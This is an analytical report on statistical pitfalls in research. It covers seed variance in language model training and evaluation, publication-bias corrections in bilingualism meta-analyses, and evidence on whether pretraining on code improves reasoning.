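Many papers on mathematical reasoning have relied on much less. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers could change its average score by up to 8 points.

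They then retested published models under standard conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME paper and three on MATH-500. The table shows scores for four of the models before and after the training in question.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 | 84.9 → 84.1 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
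| Oat-Zero 7B, reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| OpenThinker, supervised fine-tuning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, while Oat-Zero improved on the 2024 exam but not the 2025 one.

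Ten runs on the same 30 questions average out the luck in a model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. This is why Wang criticises error bars based only on repeated runs. The second AIME exam adds a fresh sample of questions, and DeepScaleR's improvement is more believable because it appeared on both exams.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. Their evidence for this is weaker because the models they compared had different starting points and training data. Huan and colleagues, who controlled both, found that reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics.

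### One training run per condition

Repeated testing gives a more precise score for one model. But a transfer claim is about a kind of training, and each model is only one example of what that training can produce. Similarly, a researcher who gave 10,000 questions to one pupil from each of two courses would learn almost nothing about which course was better, even though she would know very accurately which pupil was better.

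For two kinds of training with R runs each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

standard error = √(2σ² / R + e²)

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and e is the error from the questions and answers. Suppose σ is 2 points and e is 0.5 points. Getting e that low already takes thousands of questions. With one run per condition, the standard error is 2.9 points. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to 2.8, while five runs per condition would reduce it to 1.4.

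Adding more questions can't remove the chance variation between training runs, because that variation affects many answers at once. Wang tested this by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The statistical test allows for a significant difference in 5 per cent of such pairs. Significant differences were more common than that on one benchmark of factual questions, but less common on another benchmark. A developer who trains one model with code and one without could therefore find a significant difference even if the code had no effect.

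### How much training runs vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to make the models more accurate with better data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

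The power formula also works for training runs, where g is the expected difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, that standard deviation was 4.4 points and the largest effect was 6.3 points, so g would be 1.43 and 80 per cent power would take about eight runs per condition. They wanted 90 per cent power and calculated that it would take 11 runs for that effect and 40 for one of 3.2 points, but both numbers exceeded their budget. These figures are rough because three runs are too few to measure the spread well. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

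All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length. But the low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others, so part of the drop in accuracy was probably due to formatting.

Pretraining results can vary less from run to run. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across runs, except for two of the ten at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in error during training. But runs with similar averages often got different questions right. Their answers agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

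A steady average score doesn't guarantee a steady transfer effect, which may be much smaller than the score itself. One example is the claim that a model learns ordinary language faster if it first trains on an artificial language of nested brackets. An earlier study had reported that this saved a third of the training text for a model with a billion parameters, on the basis of one run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried it with three seeds in six languages. Their smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and method of splitting text into tokens:

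| Result across the three seeds | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Gain in every run | 20 |
| Gain in some runs, loss in others | 22 |
| Loss in every run | 6 |

If the brackets had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, about 6 combinations would gain in every run, 6 would lose in every run and 36 would be mixed. The brackets therefore probably help in some cases, most clearly in English, where seven of the eight combinations gained in every run. This is only a rough check, because the combinations share some comparison runs. But almost half of the combinations gained in some runs and lost in others, so a researcher with a single run could have reported either result.

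*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a more stable result from a similar method. The average gain over a range of tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in runs with three different seeds. In the same runs, the effect on a test of grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. The average gain is convincing, but a single run could have suggested either that the method helps with grammar or that it hurts.

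### A transfer claim with four seeds

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* has a weakness in its low starting score on MATH-500, but it handles training variation well. It repeats both the supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning with four seeds and reports the average and standard deviation for each transfer test.

The most useful result is on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. The base model already answered these in the right format and scored 83 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning on counterexamples the average was 82 per cent, and after reinforcement learning it was 88, with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 points between seeds. With this many questions and four runs, a 5-point gain is unlikely to be chance. The paper acknowledges that part of the much larger gain on MATH-500 comes from format.

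The extra seeds changed one of their conclusions. They had compared two rewards for finding counterexamples, which must meet a statement's conditions but break its conclusion. The simple reward gave credit only for breaking the conclusion, while the other also gave partial credit for meeting the conditions. With the first seed, the model trained with the simple reward was 11 points better at recognizing true theorems as true when asked directly. With the other three seeds, the difference was 1, 19 and −15 points. They therefore limited their claim to a second version of the test, which used the same style of prompt as the training. On that version, the simple reward was ahead by at least 22 points with every seed.

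The study used four seeds, but it has no control group trained with random rewards, and its AIME test has only 30 questions. Solving word problems is also fairly similar to finding counterexamples in mathematics, so the result is not evidence of transfer to distant tasks.

### When a second pretraining run costs too much

A university laboratory can do four fine-tuning runs, but few developers can pretrain a large model twice just to measure the effect of chance. They could instead repeat only the end of training, which takes less compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes running the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each on different data. The three versions averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks. Because they shared most of their training, these differences probably understate how much complete runs would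 vary.

Before training one large model with code and one without, a developer could train five small models of each kind, just as Petty and colleagues trained five for each of their mixtures. The small models would show how much results vary between runs and whether the effect of code is consistent, though the effect may change with model size. *Signal and Noise* (2025), an analysis of 375 models and 30 benchmarks, found that small models are a better guide to large ones on benchmarks where the differences between models are large compared with the noise.

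She could also train six models with 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent code, instead of three with none and three with 50 per cent. If code made no difference, the chance of the scores rising at every step would be 1 in 720, so a steady rise is good evidence of an effect even with one run at each percentage. In a fixed-budget comparison, however, the trend would reflect both the added code and the text it replaced.

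Finally, she can average the scores of several checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. In Wang's example, two versions of a model were trained differently from the same starting point. On 500 software problems, the difference between their scores fell just short of significance at a single checkpoint but was clearly significant when he averaged five consecutive ones. Checkpoints from one run share its starting values and most of its data, so averaging them mainly reduces testing noise and does little to reduce the variation between runs.

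## Correcting for results that were never reported

A large, well-designed study can still mislead readers if they see it only because it found an effect. Suppose 40 teams test for a bilingual advantage that doesn't exist. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one team will find a significant advantage by chance, and about one will find a significant disadvantage. If only the first team publishes, readers will wrongly conclude that the advantage exists, even if the paper contains no mistakes.

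In *Cognitive advantage in bilingualism*, De Bruin, Treccani and Della Sala (2015) admit to an example of unreported results from their own work. For a 2009 paper, Treccani, Della Sala and others gave the same participants four tasks. Bilinguals and monolinguals differed on one of them, and the team submitted only that result to a journal.

### From conference to journal

De Bruin and colleagues used conference abstracts to find out how often studies went unpublished. Researchers often present a study at a conference before they write it up, so the abstracts include work that never reached a journal. They searched 169 conferences held between 1999 and 2012, found 128 abstracts on bilingualism and executive function, and could classify 104 of them. They then checked which studies a journal had accepted by February 2014.

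| Result in the abstract | Abstracts | Accepted by a journal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual advantage | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| Mixed, mostly supporting an advantage | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Mixed, partly challenging an advantage | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| No difference, or a bilingual disadvantage | 17 | 5 | 29% |

Overall, 63 per cent of the supporting studies reached a journal, compared with 36 per cent of the challenging ones. Sample size doesn't explain the gap, since the supporting studies averaged 31 people per group and the challenging ones 28.

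Other fields have the same problem. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts*, a review covering 29,729 abstracts, found that positive results were 1.30 times as likely as others to reach full publication. The ratio for bilingualism is 1.75 (63 divided by 36), but it is based on only 104 abstracts, so its margin of error runs from about 1.15 to 2.7. Research on bilingualism may therefore be no worse than research in general.

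The count can't show whether journals rejected the missing studies or their authors never submitted them. Journals probably rejected some. De Bruin and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, who sent reviewers papers with identical methods but different results. The reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results were positive.

### Objections to the count

Bialystok and four colleagues objected in the same journal that nobody knew how many studies with each kind of result researchers had submitted for publication. *Bilingualism and cognitive advantage* (2015), a blog post, quotes passages from their reply alongside responses to it. De Bruin and colleagues had sent a short questionnaire to the researchers who wrote the 52 unpublished abstracts, but 33 did not reply or refused to fill it in. The completed questionnaires suggested that more than half of the null or negative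 findings had never gone to a journal.

Bialystok's group also attributed the shortage of published negative results to the choice of tasks, because bilinguals tend to do worse on verbal tests. De Bruin and colleagues repeated the analysis without any verbal materials and got the same result.

The two sides also disagree about how much a null result shows. In *Null Results in Bilingualism Research*, Bialystok (2019) argues that a single null result has no meaning, because an experiment can fail for many reasons. She writes that publishing every null result would be as bad as publishing every experiment that reaches significance. She does give weight to null results that recur, and more than a decade of them has convinced her that young bilingual and monolingual adults do equally well on simple tests of executive function.

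Weak studies provide little evidence whether their results are positive or null, and the studies supporting and challenging the bilingual advantage were about equally weak. If the true effect were 0.30, the average supporting study would have had a 19 per cent chance of detecting it, and the average challenging study 17 per cent. A journal that rejected weak studies regardless of their results would have rejected both kinds.

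Leivada (2023) raised a more damaging challenge in *A Classification Bias and an Exclusion Bias Jointly Overinflated the Estimation of Publication Biases*. She searched for the unpublished studies again, this time counting dissertations, book chapters, conference proceedings and papers that had appeared since. By her count, 33 of the 40 positive studies and 14 of the 17 null or negative ones had come out in some form, or 82 per cent of each.

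This shows that most of the null results became available in some form. But students have to hand in a dissertation whatever they find, so dissertations are weak evidence of whether authors and journals favour positive results. In the published reviews of Leivada's article, one referee also questioned whether all of these documents count as publications. Leivada lists each one, so the journal articles can be counted separately. By 2023, 31 of the 40 positive studies (78 per cent) had appeared as journal articles, compared with 8 of the 17 others (47 per cent). The gap remains but is smaller than in 2014, and it is rather uncertain because one group has only 17 studies.

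### Funnel plots, PET and PEESE

Following conference abstracts to publication takes a lot of work and misses studies that nobody presented. Statisticians therefore look in the published studies for signs that others are missing.

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more widely because of chance, so the dots should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the lower left of the funnel is empty. De Bruin and colleagues found a clear gap there when they plotted 176 comparisons from 41 published papers.

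The precision-effect test, or PET, turns this pattern into a correction. It fits a straight line through the dots, giving more weight to precise studies:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)

The slope b₁ shows how much the effect grows as studies become less precise. The intercept b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero, and it serves as the corrected estimate. A related method, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error instead:

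effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

Here are five invented studies of a bilingual advantage:

| People per group | Standard error | Standard error squared | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.1000 | 0.64 |

The three small studies only just reach significance, which is suspicious in itself. A simple average of the five effects is 0.34. A meta-analysis would usually weight each study by 1 / (standard error)², which brings the average down to 0.10. With the same weights, the two regressions give:

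PET: effect = −0.08 + 2.26 × (standard error)

PEESE: effect = 0.03 + 7.22 × (standard error)²

So the same five studies suggest a small advantage, a small disadvantage or almost nothing, depending on the method.

Suppose the true effect is zero and journals accept only significant advantages. The published effects will then average about 2.3 standard errors at every sample size, so the dots lie around a straight line through zero and PET correctly estimates an effect of zero. If there is a true effect, however, large studies will usually detect it, so selection excludes few of them. As the standard error shrinks, the dots level off near the true value. A straight line can't level off, so PET's estimate is too low. The PEESE curve follows the dots better because it is nearly flat where the standard error is close to zero.

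Analysts therefore need a rough idea of the true effect before they can choose the method for estimating it. Many run PET first and switch to PEESE only if the intercept is significantly above zero. In the example it isn't, so they would report −0.08. *Is Bilingualism Associated with Enhanced Executive Functioning in Adults?* (Lehtonen, Soveri and colleagues, 2018) describes a different rule, in which analysts switch to PEESE when the slope is significant. The slope in the example is significant, so that rule gives 0.03.

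### What the meta-analyses found

*Meta-Analysis Reveals a Bilingual Advantage That Is Dependent on Task and Age* (Ware, Kirkovski and Lum, 2020) reviews earlier meta-analyses. In the first, Olusola Adesope and colleagues (2010) found a very large effect on attentional control. Later ones by Seamus Donnelly and colleagues and by Paap found small effects that disappeared after correction. Two other meta-analyses cover children, one by Gunnerud, ten Braak and colleagues (2020) and the other by Lowe and colleagues (2021), *The Bilingual Advantage in Children's Executive Functioning Is Not Related to Language Status*.

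| Meta-analysis | Sample | Pooled effect (g) | After correction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adesope, 2010 | 63 studies, all ages | 0.96 (attentional control) | No correction | Fail-safe N |
| De Bruin, 2015 | 41 published papers, all ages | 0.30 | No correction | Funnel plot |
| Lehtonen, 2018 | 152 studies, 891 effect sizes, adults | 0.06 | −0.08 | PET-PEESE, adapted |
| Donnelly, 2019 | 80 studies, all ages | 0.11 | Not significant | PET-PEESE |
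| Paap, 2019 | 109 studies | 0.11 | −0.02 | PET-PEESE |
| Gunnerud, 2020 | 143 comparisons, 583 effect sizes, children | 0.06 | Advantage remained only in switching | Tests of each component |
| Ware, 2020 | 170 studies, all ages | 0.12 (aged 18–29) to 0.49 (50 and over) | Methods disagreed | Four methods |
| Lowe, 2021 | 1,194 effect sizes, 23,414 children | 0.08 | −0.04 | Adjustment for publication bias |

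The corrected figure for adults, −0.08, is not significantly different from zero, and PET can easily overcorrect, so the figure doesn't mean that bilingualism harms executive function. Lehtonen and colleagues also had to adapt the method, because many of their 891 effects came from the same groups of people.

Before any correction, De Bruin and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.30 from published papers alone. Lehtonen and colleagues, who also searched for dissertations and other unpublished work and wrote to authors for missing data, estimated 0.06. The two teams chose their studies and tasks differently, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that finding the missing studies can matter more than correcting for them with a formula.

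Gunnerud and colleagues found a small bilingual advantage in switching between tasks that remained after correction for publication bias. The advantages in inhibition (on tests without rewards) and monitoring showed signs of that bias, and the team saw little support for an advantage in executive function overall. Others have summarised the result more broadly, as a small advantage that remained after correction.

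### Why the methods disagree

Ware and colleagues checked for publication bias in four ways. PET-PEESE and Egger's test, which looks for a slope in the funnel plot, both detected it, but two older methods, fail-safe N and trim and fill, did not. Fail-safe N is the number of unreported null studies needed to make the pooled effect non-significant. By a common rule, a meta-analysis is robust to publication bias if this number exceeds five times the number of studies plus ten, which is 325 for 63 studies. But a tiny or exaggerated effect can pass this test easily, since it concerns only significance. Trim and fill adds mirror images of the studies that most skew the funnel plot until the plot is symmetrical.

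According to Ware and colleagues, PET-PEESE may overestimate the effect of publication bias, while the other three methods tend to underestimate it. They argue that the case for bias would be stronger if all the methods agreed. Requiring agreement is too strict, because a method that often misses bias will often disagree with one that finds it.

These methods can overcorrect, though, when small studies have larger effects for reasons other than selective reporting. Leivada cites the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, who simulated 100 studies with varying true effects and reported all of them. Many of the resulting funnel plots were still lopsided. He points out that researchers often use larger samples when they expect a smaller effect.

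The bilingual data could have a similar problem. Ware and colleagues found a much larger advantage in people over 50 than in young adults, and older people are harder to recruit than students. If the studies of older people were smaller for that reason, the funnel plot would be lopsided even if no studies were missing, and PET would remove part of a real benefit. Applying the correction separately to each age group would address this, but it would leave fewer studies for each regression.

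PET can also correct too little. It relies most on the large studies, so it can't remove a bias that affects large and small studies alike, such as the bias from reporting only the measures that showed an effect.

John Grundy's 2020 meta-analysis reached a very different conclusion from the others. According to Paap and Majoubi, his main argument is the familiar one that significant differences favour bilinguals more often than monolinguals. He rules out publication bias as the cause because 37 studies that never appeared in journals favoured bilinguals just as often as the published ones.

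A small effect can produce a surplus of this kind. With 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.06, about 4.2 per cent of studies would find a significant bilingual advantage and 1.4 per cent a significant disadvantage, a ratio of three to one. But an effect that small can't explain why 54 per cent of the 46 studies in one review that Ware and colleagues cite reported an advantage. Either the effect is much larger in some groups of people, or researchers are selecting results before they write the paper.

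### Selection inside a study

Paap and Majoubi favour the second explanation. They cite a survey of 2,000 research psychologists by Leslie John and colleagues:

- 65 per cent admitted that they had not reported all of a study's measures.
- 57 per cent had decided to collect more data when a result was not significant.
- 48 per cent had submitted only the experiments that "worked".
- 41 per cent had rerun an analysis with outliers removed.

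Researchers who admitted to a practice didn't necessarily use it every time, so the survey can't show how many published results were affected. But Paap and Majoubi describe a simulation in which such practices raised the false positive rate to nearly 40 per cent.

If bilingualism has no effect and a team uses four unrelated tasks, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference (1 − 0.95⁴). If the team reports only that task, readers will think the chance was 5 per cent. In de Bruin and colleagues' data, abstracts supporting a bilingual advantage reported an average of 1.6 tasks, and those challenging it reported 2.2. Some teams with supporting results may have left out tasks that showed nothing, though a study with more tasks also has more chances to produce a mixed result.

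This weakens Grundy's argument from unpublished work. A student who hopes to please a supervisor also has a reason to look harder for a bilingual advantage than for a monolingual one. But Paap and Majoubi have no direct evidence that this happened in the 37 studies. They infer it mainly from the survey and the incentives.

The incentives may also have changed. Lehtonen and colleagues cite an analysis of publication trends that found a marked increase in studies challenging the advantage from 2014 onwards. The challenging studies from that year also attracted more citations than the supporting ones. Once null results are fashionable, researchers can selectively report those too.

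In *How biases inflate scientific evidence*, De Bruin and Della Sala (2015) recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and methods before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Registered reports deal with selection by both authors and journals, which no statistical correction can do.

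### The same choices in machine learning

A researcher who trains a language model has much the same opportunities, and trying another option is often cheaper than recruiting another participant.

| In psychology | In model training |
|---|---|
| Report only the tasks that showed a difference | Report only the benchmarks that improved |
| Keep adding participants until the result is significant | Keep training and report the best checkpoint |
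| Remove outliers after seeing the result | Treat a run with a disappointing seed as a failure and leave it out |
| Choose the analysis that favours the hypothesis | Choose the prompt that suits the trained model |
| Choose a weak comparison group | Use a base model with an understated score |

Suppose training on code has no effect on 20 unrelated benchmarks, and chance moves each score by about 2 points. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one benchmark will show a significant gain. If the researcher reports only the five largest gains, they will average about 2.4 points. Choosing among prompts can also inflate results. If ten equally good prompts give scores that vary by 2 points through chance, the best score will be about 3 points above average. Giving the trained model its best prompt and the base model an ordinary one would then produce an apparent transfer effect of about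 3 points, even though training had no effect.

Gavin Leech and colleagues describe more than forty such habits in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), including cherry-picked results and weakened baselines. The paper gives examples but is not a survey, so it has no figure comparable to the 48 per cent of psychologists who had submitted only successful experiments.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, gives better evidence of how many results can go unreported. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best score among them would, on average, be about two standard errors too high. The versions surely differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead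 could be real. The site's operators also disputed parts of the analysis. The paper is about chatbot rankings rather than transfer, but a developer who tries 27 mixtures of code and text and reports the best one has the same problem.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published gains in mathematical reasoning, and some disappeared under standard conditions, much as the bilingual advantage declined after 2004. But we can't tell from a failed retest alone whether the developers had selected their results or just been lucky.

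### Making null results visible

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences set up a track for refutations and critiques, so that a researcher who finds an error in an influential paper has somewhere to publish it. This would help correct prominent claims, but it would do less for the many small experiments in which a new training mixture made no difference, because there is no famous result to refute.

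Registered reports would cover those as well. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried a version of this in 2020, when reviewers judged proposals before the authors had run the experiments. But a small fine-tuning experiment may take only an afternoon, so a researcher could run it in secret and then register the plan that worked. Registration is more convincing for a large pretraining run, which few people can afford to do twice.

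Individual researchers can also report what went wrong without waiting for a new format. In 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported the conclusions they had to abandon, and Riazhskykh and colleagues reported the losses their method produced.

None of the model studies discussed so far includes a funnel plot of transfer effects, and their results would be hard to combine in one. Each study would have to report an effect on a comparable scale and a standard error that includes the variation between training runs, so studies with one run per condition could not be included. Studies that add code to a corpus would also have to be plotted separately from those that replace text with code.

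Even with all these data, the plot could mislead. Small models take less compute to train repeatedly, so their results will often be the most precise, while a very large model may have only one or two runs. If transfer increases with model size, the least precise studies will show the largest effects even if every result is reported. PET would remove this pattern as if it were publication bias. To avoid this, analysts would have to compare models of similar size or include size in the regression.

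A count like de Bruin and colleagues' would be an easier place to start. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its submissions and leaves the rejected ones online. Someone could collect every submission that tests whether training on one kind of data improves another ability, classify the results without looking at the decisions, and compare the acceptance rates. That would show whether reviewers prefer positive results. To learn about experiments that nobody submitted, researchers would need the training logs of laboratories and companies, including those from runs that produced nothing useful.

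## Does training on code improve reasoning?

The belief that code teaches language models to reason goes back to a 2022 comparison of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had released. Fu and Khot observed that the second series was better than the first at reasoning step by step and at using information from much earlier in a text, and they suggested that code in the training data was partly responsible. The guess was reasonable, because a program has to spell out every step, and a variable defined on its third line must still mean the same thing on its fortieth. But OpenAI had not disclosed all the differences between the two series.

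Developers have since used much more code. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta raised code's share of the pretraining data from 4.5 per cent for Llama 2 to 17 per cent for Llama 3. Developers also want models that can program, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone expected transfer.

Some papers now repeat as background the idea that training on code improves reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) says the logical structure of code helps models "develop strong reasoning abilities". *CrossTrace* (2026) cites Petty and colleagues for gains in structured reasoning but doesn't mention that performance on other tasks fell in the same experiments.

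### How much code adds in pretraining

In Ma and colleagues' early experiment, the model trained on code had far more training data than the models trained without it. Petty and colleagues add that the models also differed slightly in their design and training settings.

Aryabumi and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant, pretraining each 470-million-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text. Another was trained on equal amounts of code and text for the first half, then on text with 10 per cent code for the second. On average across eleven tests of reasoning in ordinary language, the text-only model scored 49.0 and the other 53.0, which is the widely quoted relative gain of 8.2 per cent. The reported 4.2 per cent gain in world knowledge was a rise from 9.5 to 9.9.

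Developers often finish pretraining with a short stage of especially good data. Aryabumi and colleagues did this for each of their models, using 40 billion tokens of selected text, mathematics, instructions and code. About 8 billion of these tokens were code, even for the model that had not been trained on any code before.

| Training before the final stage | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
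|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 53.3 | 52.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The 4-point lead in reasoning shrank to 0.8 points, and the other two recipes with code fell behind the text-only model. The text-only model may have caught up because the final stage included its first code. Consistent with this, the third recipe's reasoning score did not improve at all when Aryabumi and colleagues left code out of its final stage. But if 8 billion tokens of code at the end are enough, the 120 billion tokens that the third recipe had used earlier added very little. The paper gives one score per recipe and doesn't measure how much repeated runs vary, so the 0.8-point lead could easily be chance.

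A simpler experiment in the same paper trained each model on 200 billion tokens and varied only the share of code. Reasoning scores were highest when code made up a quarter of the data, with a relative gain of 3.4 per cent over no code. If the starting score was near 49, the gain was less than 2 points. World knowledge scores fell by 3.4 per cent with a quarter code and by 31 per cent with three-quarters.

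Two other gains also look smaller as counts. Code in the final stage raised the score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, by 42 per cent, from 2.9 per cent to 4.1 per cent, or about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319. Another language model judged answers to 200 open-ended prompts. It rated the best recipe with code higher on 37.7 per cent of them and the text-only model higher on 33.7 per cent, a difference of about eight prompts.

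An advantage measured after pretraining may also disappear after later training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. Across 20 benchmarks, the average correlation between the mixtures' accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with a billion, so the mixture that scored best before fine-tuning was often not the best afterwards.

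### Gains where the answers look like code

An average over eleven tests can hide gains on some and losses on others. Petty and colleagues looked at individual tasks, using five seeds for each mixture of code and text.

One task was to translate English sentences into a formal notation. In the notation for "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", "eat" has an agent, the hedgehog, and a theme, the cake, and the bed is attached to the cake. The test sentences put familiar words or phrases in positions that the model had not seen in training. On the harder sentences, the trend line rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when code replaced text, and by 16.5 points when code was added to text.

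The models had become better at working out which word filled which role. Better formatting does not explain the improvement, because Petty and colleagues found that code had almost no effect on how often the models' brackets balanced.

A second task tested the same kind of generalisation with ordinary English as the output. The model had to turn sentences such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive. Models trained on more code did worse, even when the amount of English text stayed the same. If code had taught a general ability to recombine familiar parts, performance on both tasks should have improved. The gain on the first task seems to depend on the answer resembling code, so it is nearer transfer than "reasoning" suggests.

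Code also helped with arithmetic, especially on longer numbers. When code replaced text, this benefit peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then declined. Scores fell on tests of general knowledge, identifying the parts that words share, understanding what speakers imply, and reasoning about imaginary situations.

To see whether code helped overall, Petty and colleagues fitted a trend line for each non-programming task in BigBench, a collection of 204 tasks. They then shuffled the code percentages within each task to see what trends chance would produce. On the multiple-choice tasks, when code replaced text, the average trend was not significantly different from chance. But the trends varied significantly more between tasks than chance would produce, and the best quarter of tasks improved more than chance would explain. Petty and colleagues conclude that code is "on balance helpful", but this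 test supports the weaker conclusion that code makes a model better at some things and worse at others.

### Code without the explanations

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, suspected that earlier studies had credited code with an effect that came from the explanations around it. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, including one for standalone code and one for code mixed with prose. The standalone code came mainly from GitHub, with its comments removed. The mixed domain included pages where snippets of code appear between a problem and its explanation.

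The researchers pretrained one model on the full corpus and another without the standalone code, but included the mixed data in both cases. To keep the total number of tokens the same, they proportionally increased the amount of data from the other six domains for the second model. The main models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks.

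| Mathematics test | Relative change with standalone code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| Average for mathematics | −14.38% |

Scores on easy school problems hardly changed, while scores on some of the hard benchmarks fell sharply. But these are relative changes, which low starting scores inflate, as they did in Huan and colleagues' index. A fall from 10 to 6 per cent correct is a relative drop of 40 per cent, while a fall from 60 to 56 is a drop of only about 7 per cent. Hard benchmarks have low scores, so they would show the largest relative falls even if training on code lowered every score by the same number of points.

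The appendix gives absolute scores for four smaller models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, with 32 and 16 experts, and two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The averages and differences below were calculated for this report from the individual test scores.

| Model | Average with code | Average without code | Difference | Difference on MATH-500 | Difference on OlympiadBench |
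|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 33.8 | 35.9 | −2.1 | −7.2 | +0.9 |
| 16 experts | 30.4 | 31.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 42.5 | 43.9 | −1.4 | −7.4 | +2.7 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 24.1 | 25.4 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +3.6 |

Training on code lowered average mathematics scores in all four models, but only by about 1 or 2 points. That is a relative fall of 3 to 6 per cent, well below 14.38 per cent. The paper's own averages, which may include further tests, fall by 1.3 to 5.0 points. The largest fall, for the smallest model, is hard to reconcile with that model's individual scores.

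MATH-500 gives the most consistent evidence against code. On OlympiadBench, code apparently cut the main model's score by nearly half, but all four smaller models did better with code. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether model size or chance caused the reversal. The table also contains some errors. For several subjects outside mathematics, the models with 16 and 32 experts have identical averages but different individual scores.

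The size of the corpus can also be misleading, because the model probably saw only a small part of the 10 trillion tokens. The appendix lists a training schedule of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each. Covering the whole corpus would require sequences of more than 200,000 tokens each. At a more common length of 4,096 tokens, the model would see about 200 billion tokens, roughly as many as the models in the other pretraining studies.

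Part of the fall in mathematics performance probably comes from having less mathematics to train on. Suppose a corpus is 20 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics. If we remove the code and scale up the rest to fill the gap, mathematics rises to 12.5 per cent, a quarter more than the model trained with code gets. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code and mathematics compete for the same token budget. Their result is useful to a developer deciding how to divide a fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't show that code damages mathematical reasoning. To test that, they would need to hold the amount of mathematics constant and replace the code with ordinary web text.

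Even so, the result counts against the idea that training on code is particularly good for reasoning. If it were, the code should have made up for the mathematics it displaced. Scores fell outside mathematics too. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four smaller models scored 2 to 8 points lower when trained with code. The benefit was in programming, where the 5-billion-parameter model solved 49 per cent of the HumanEval problems when trained with code and 25 per cent when trained without it.

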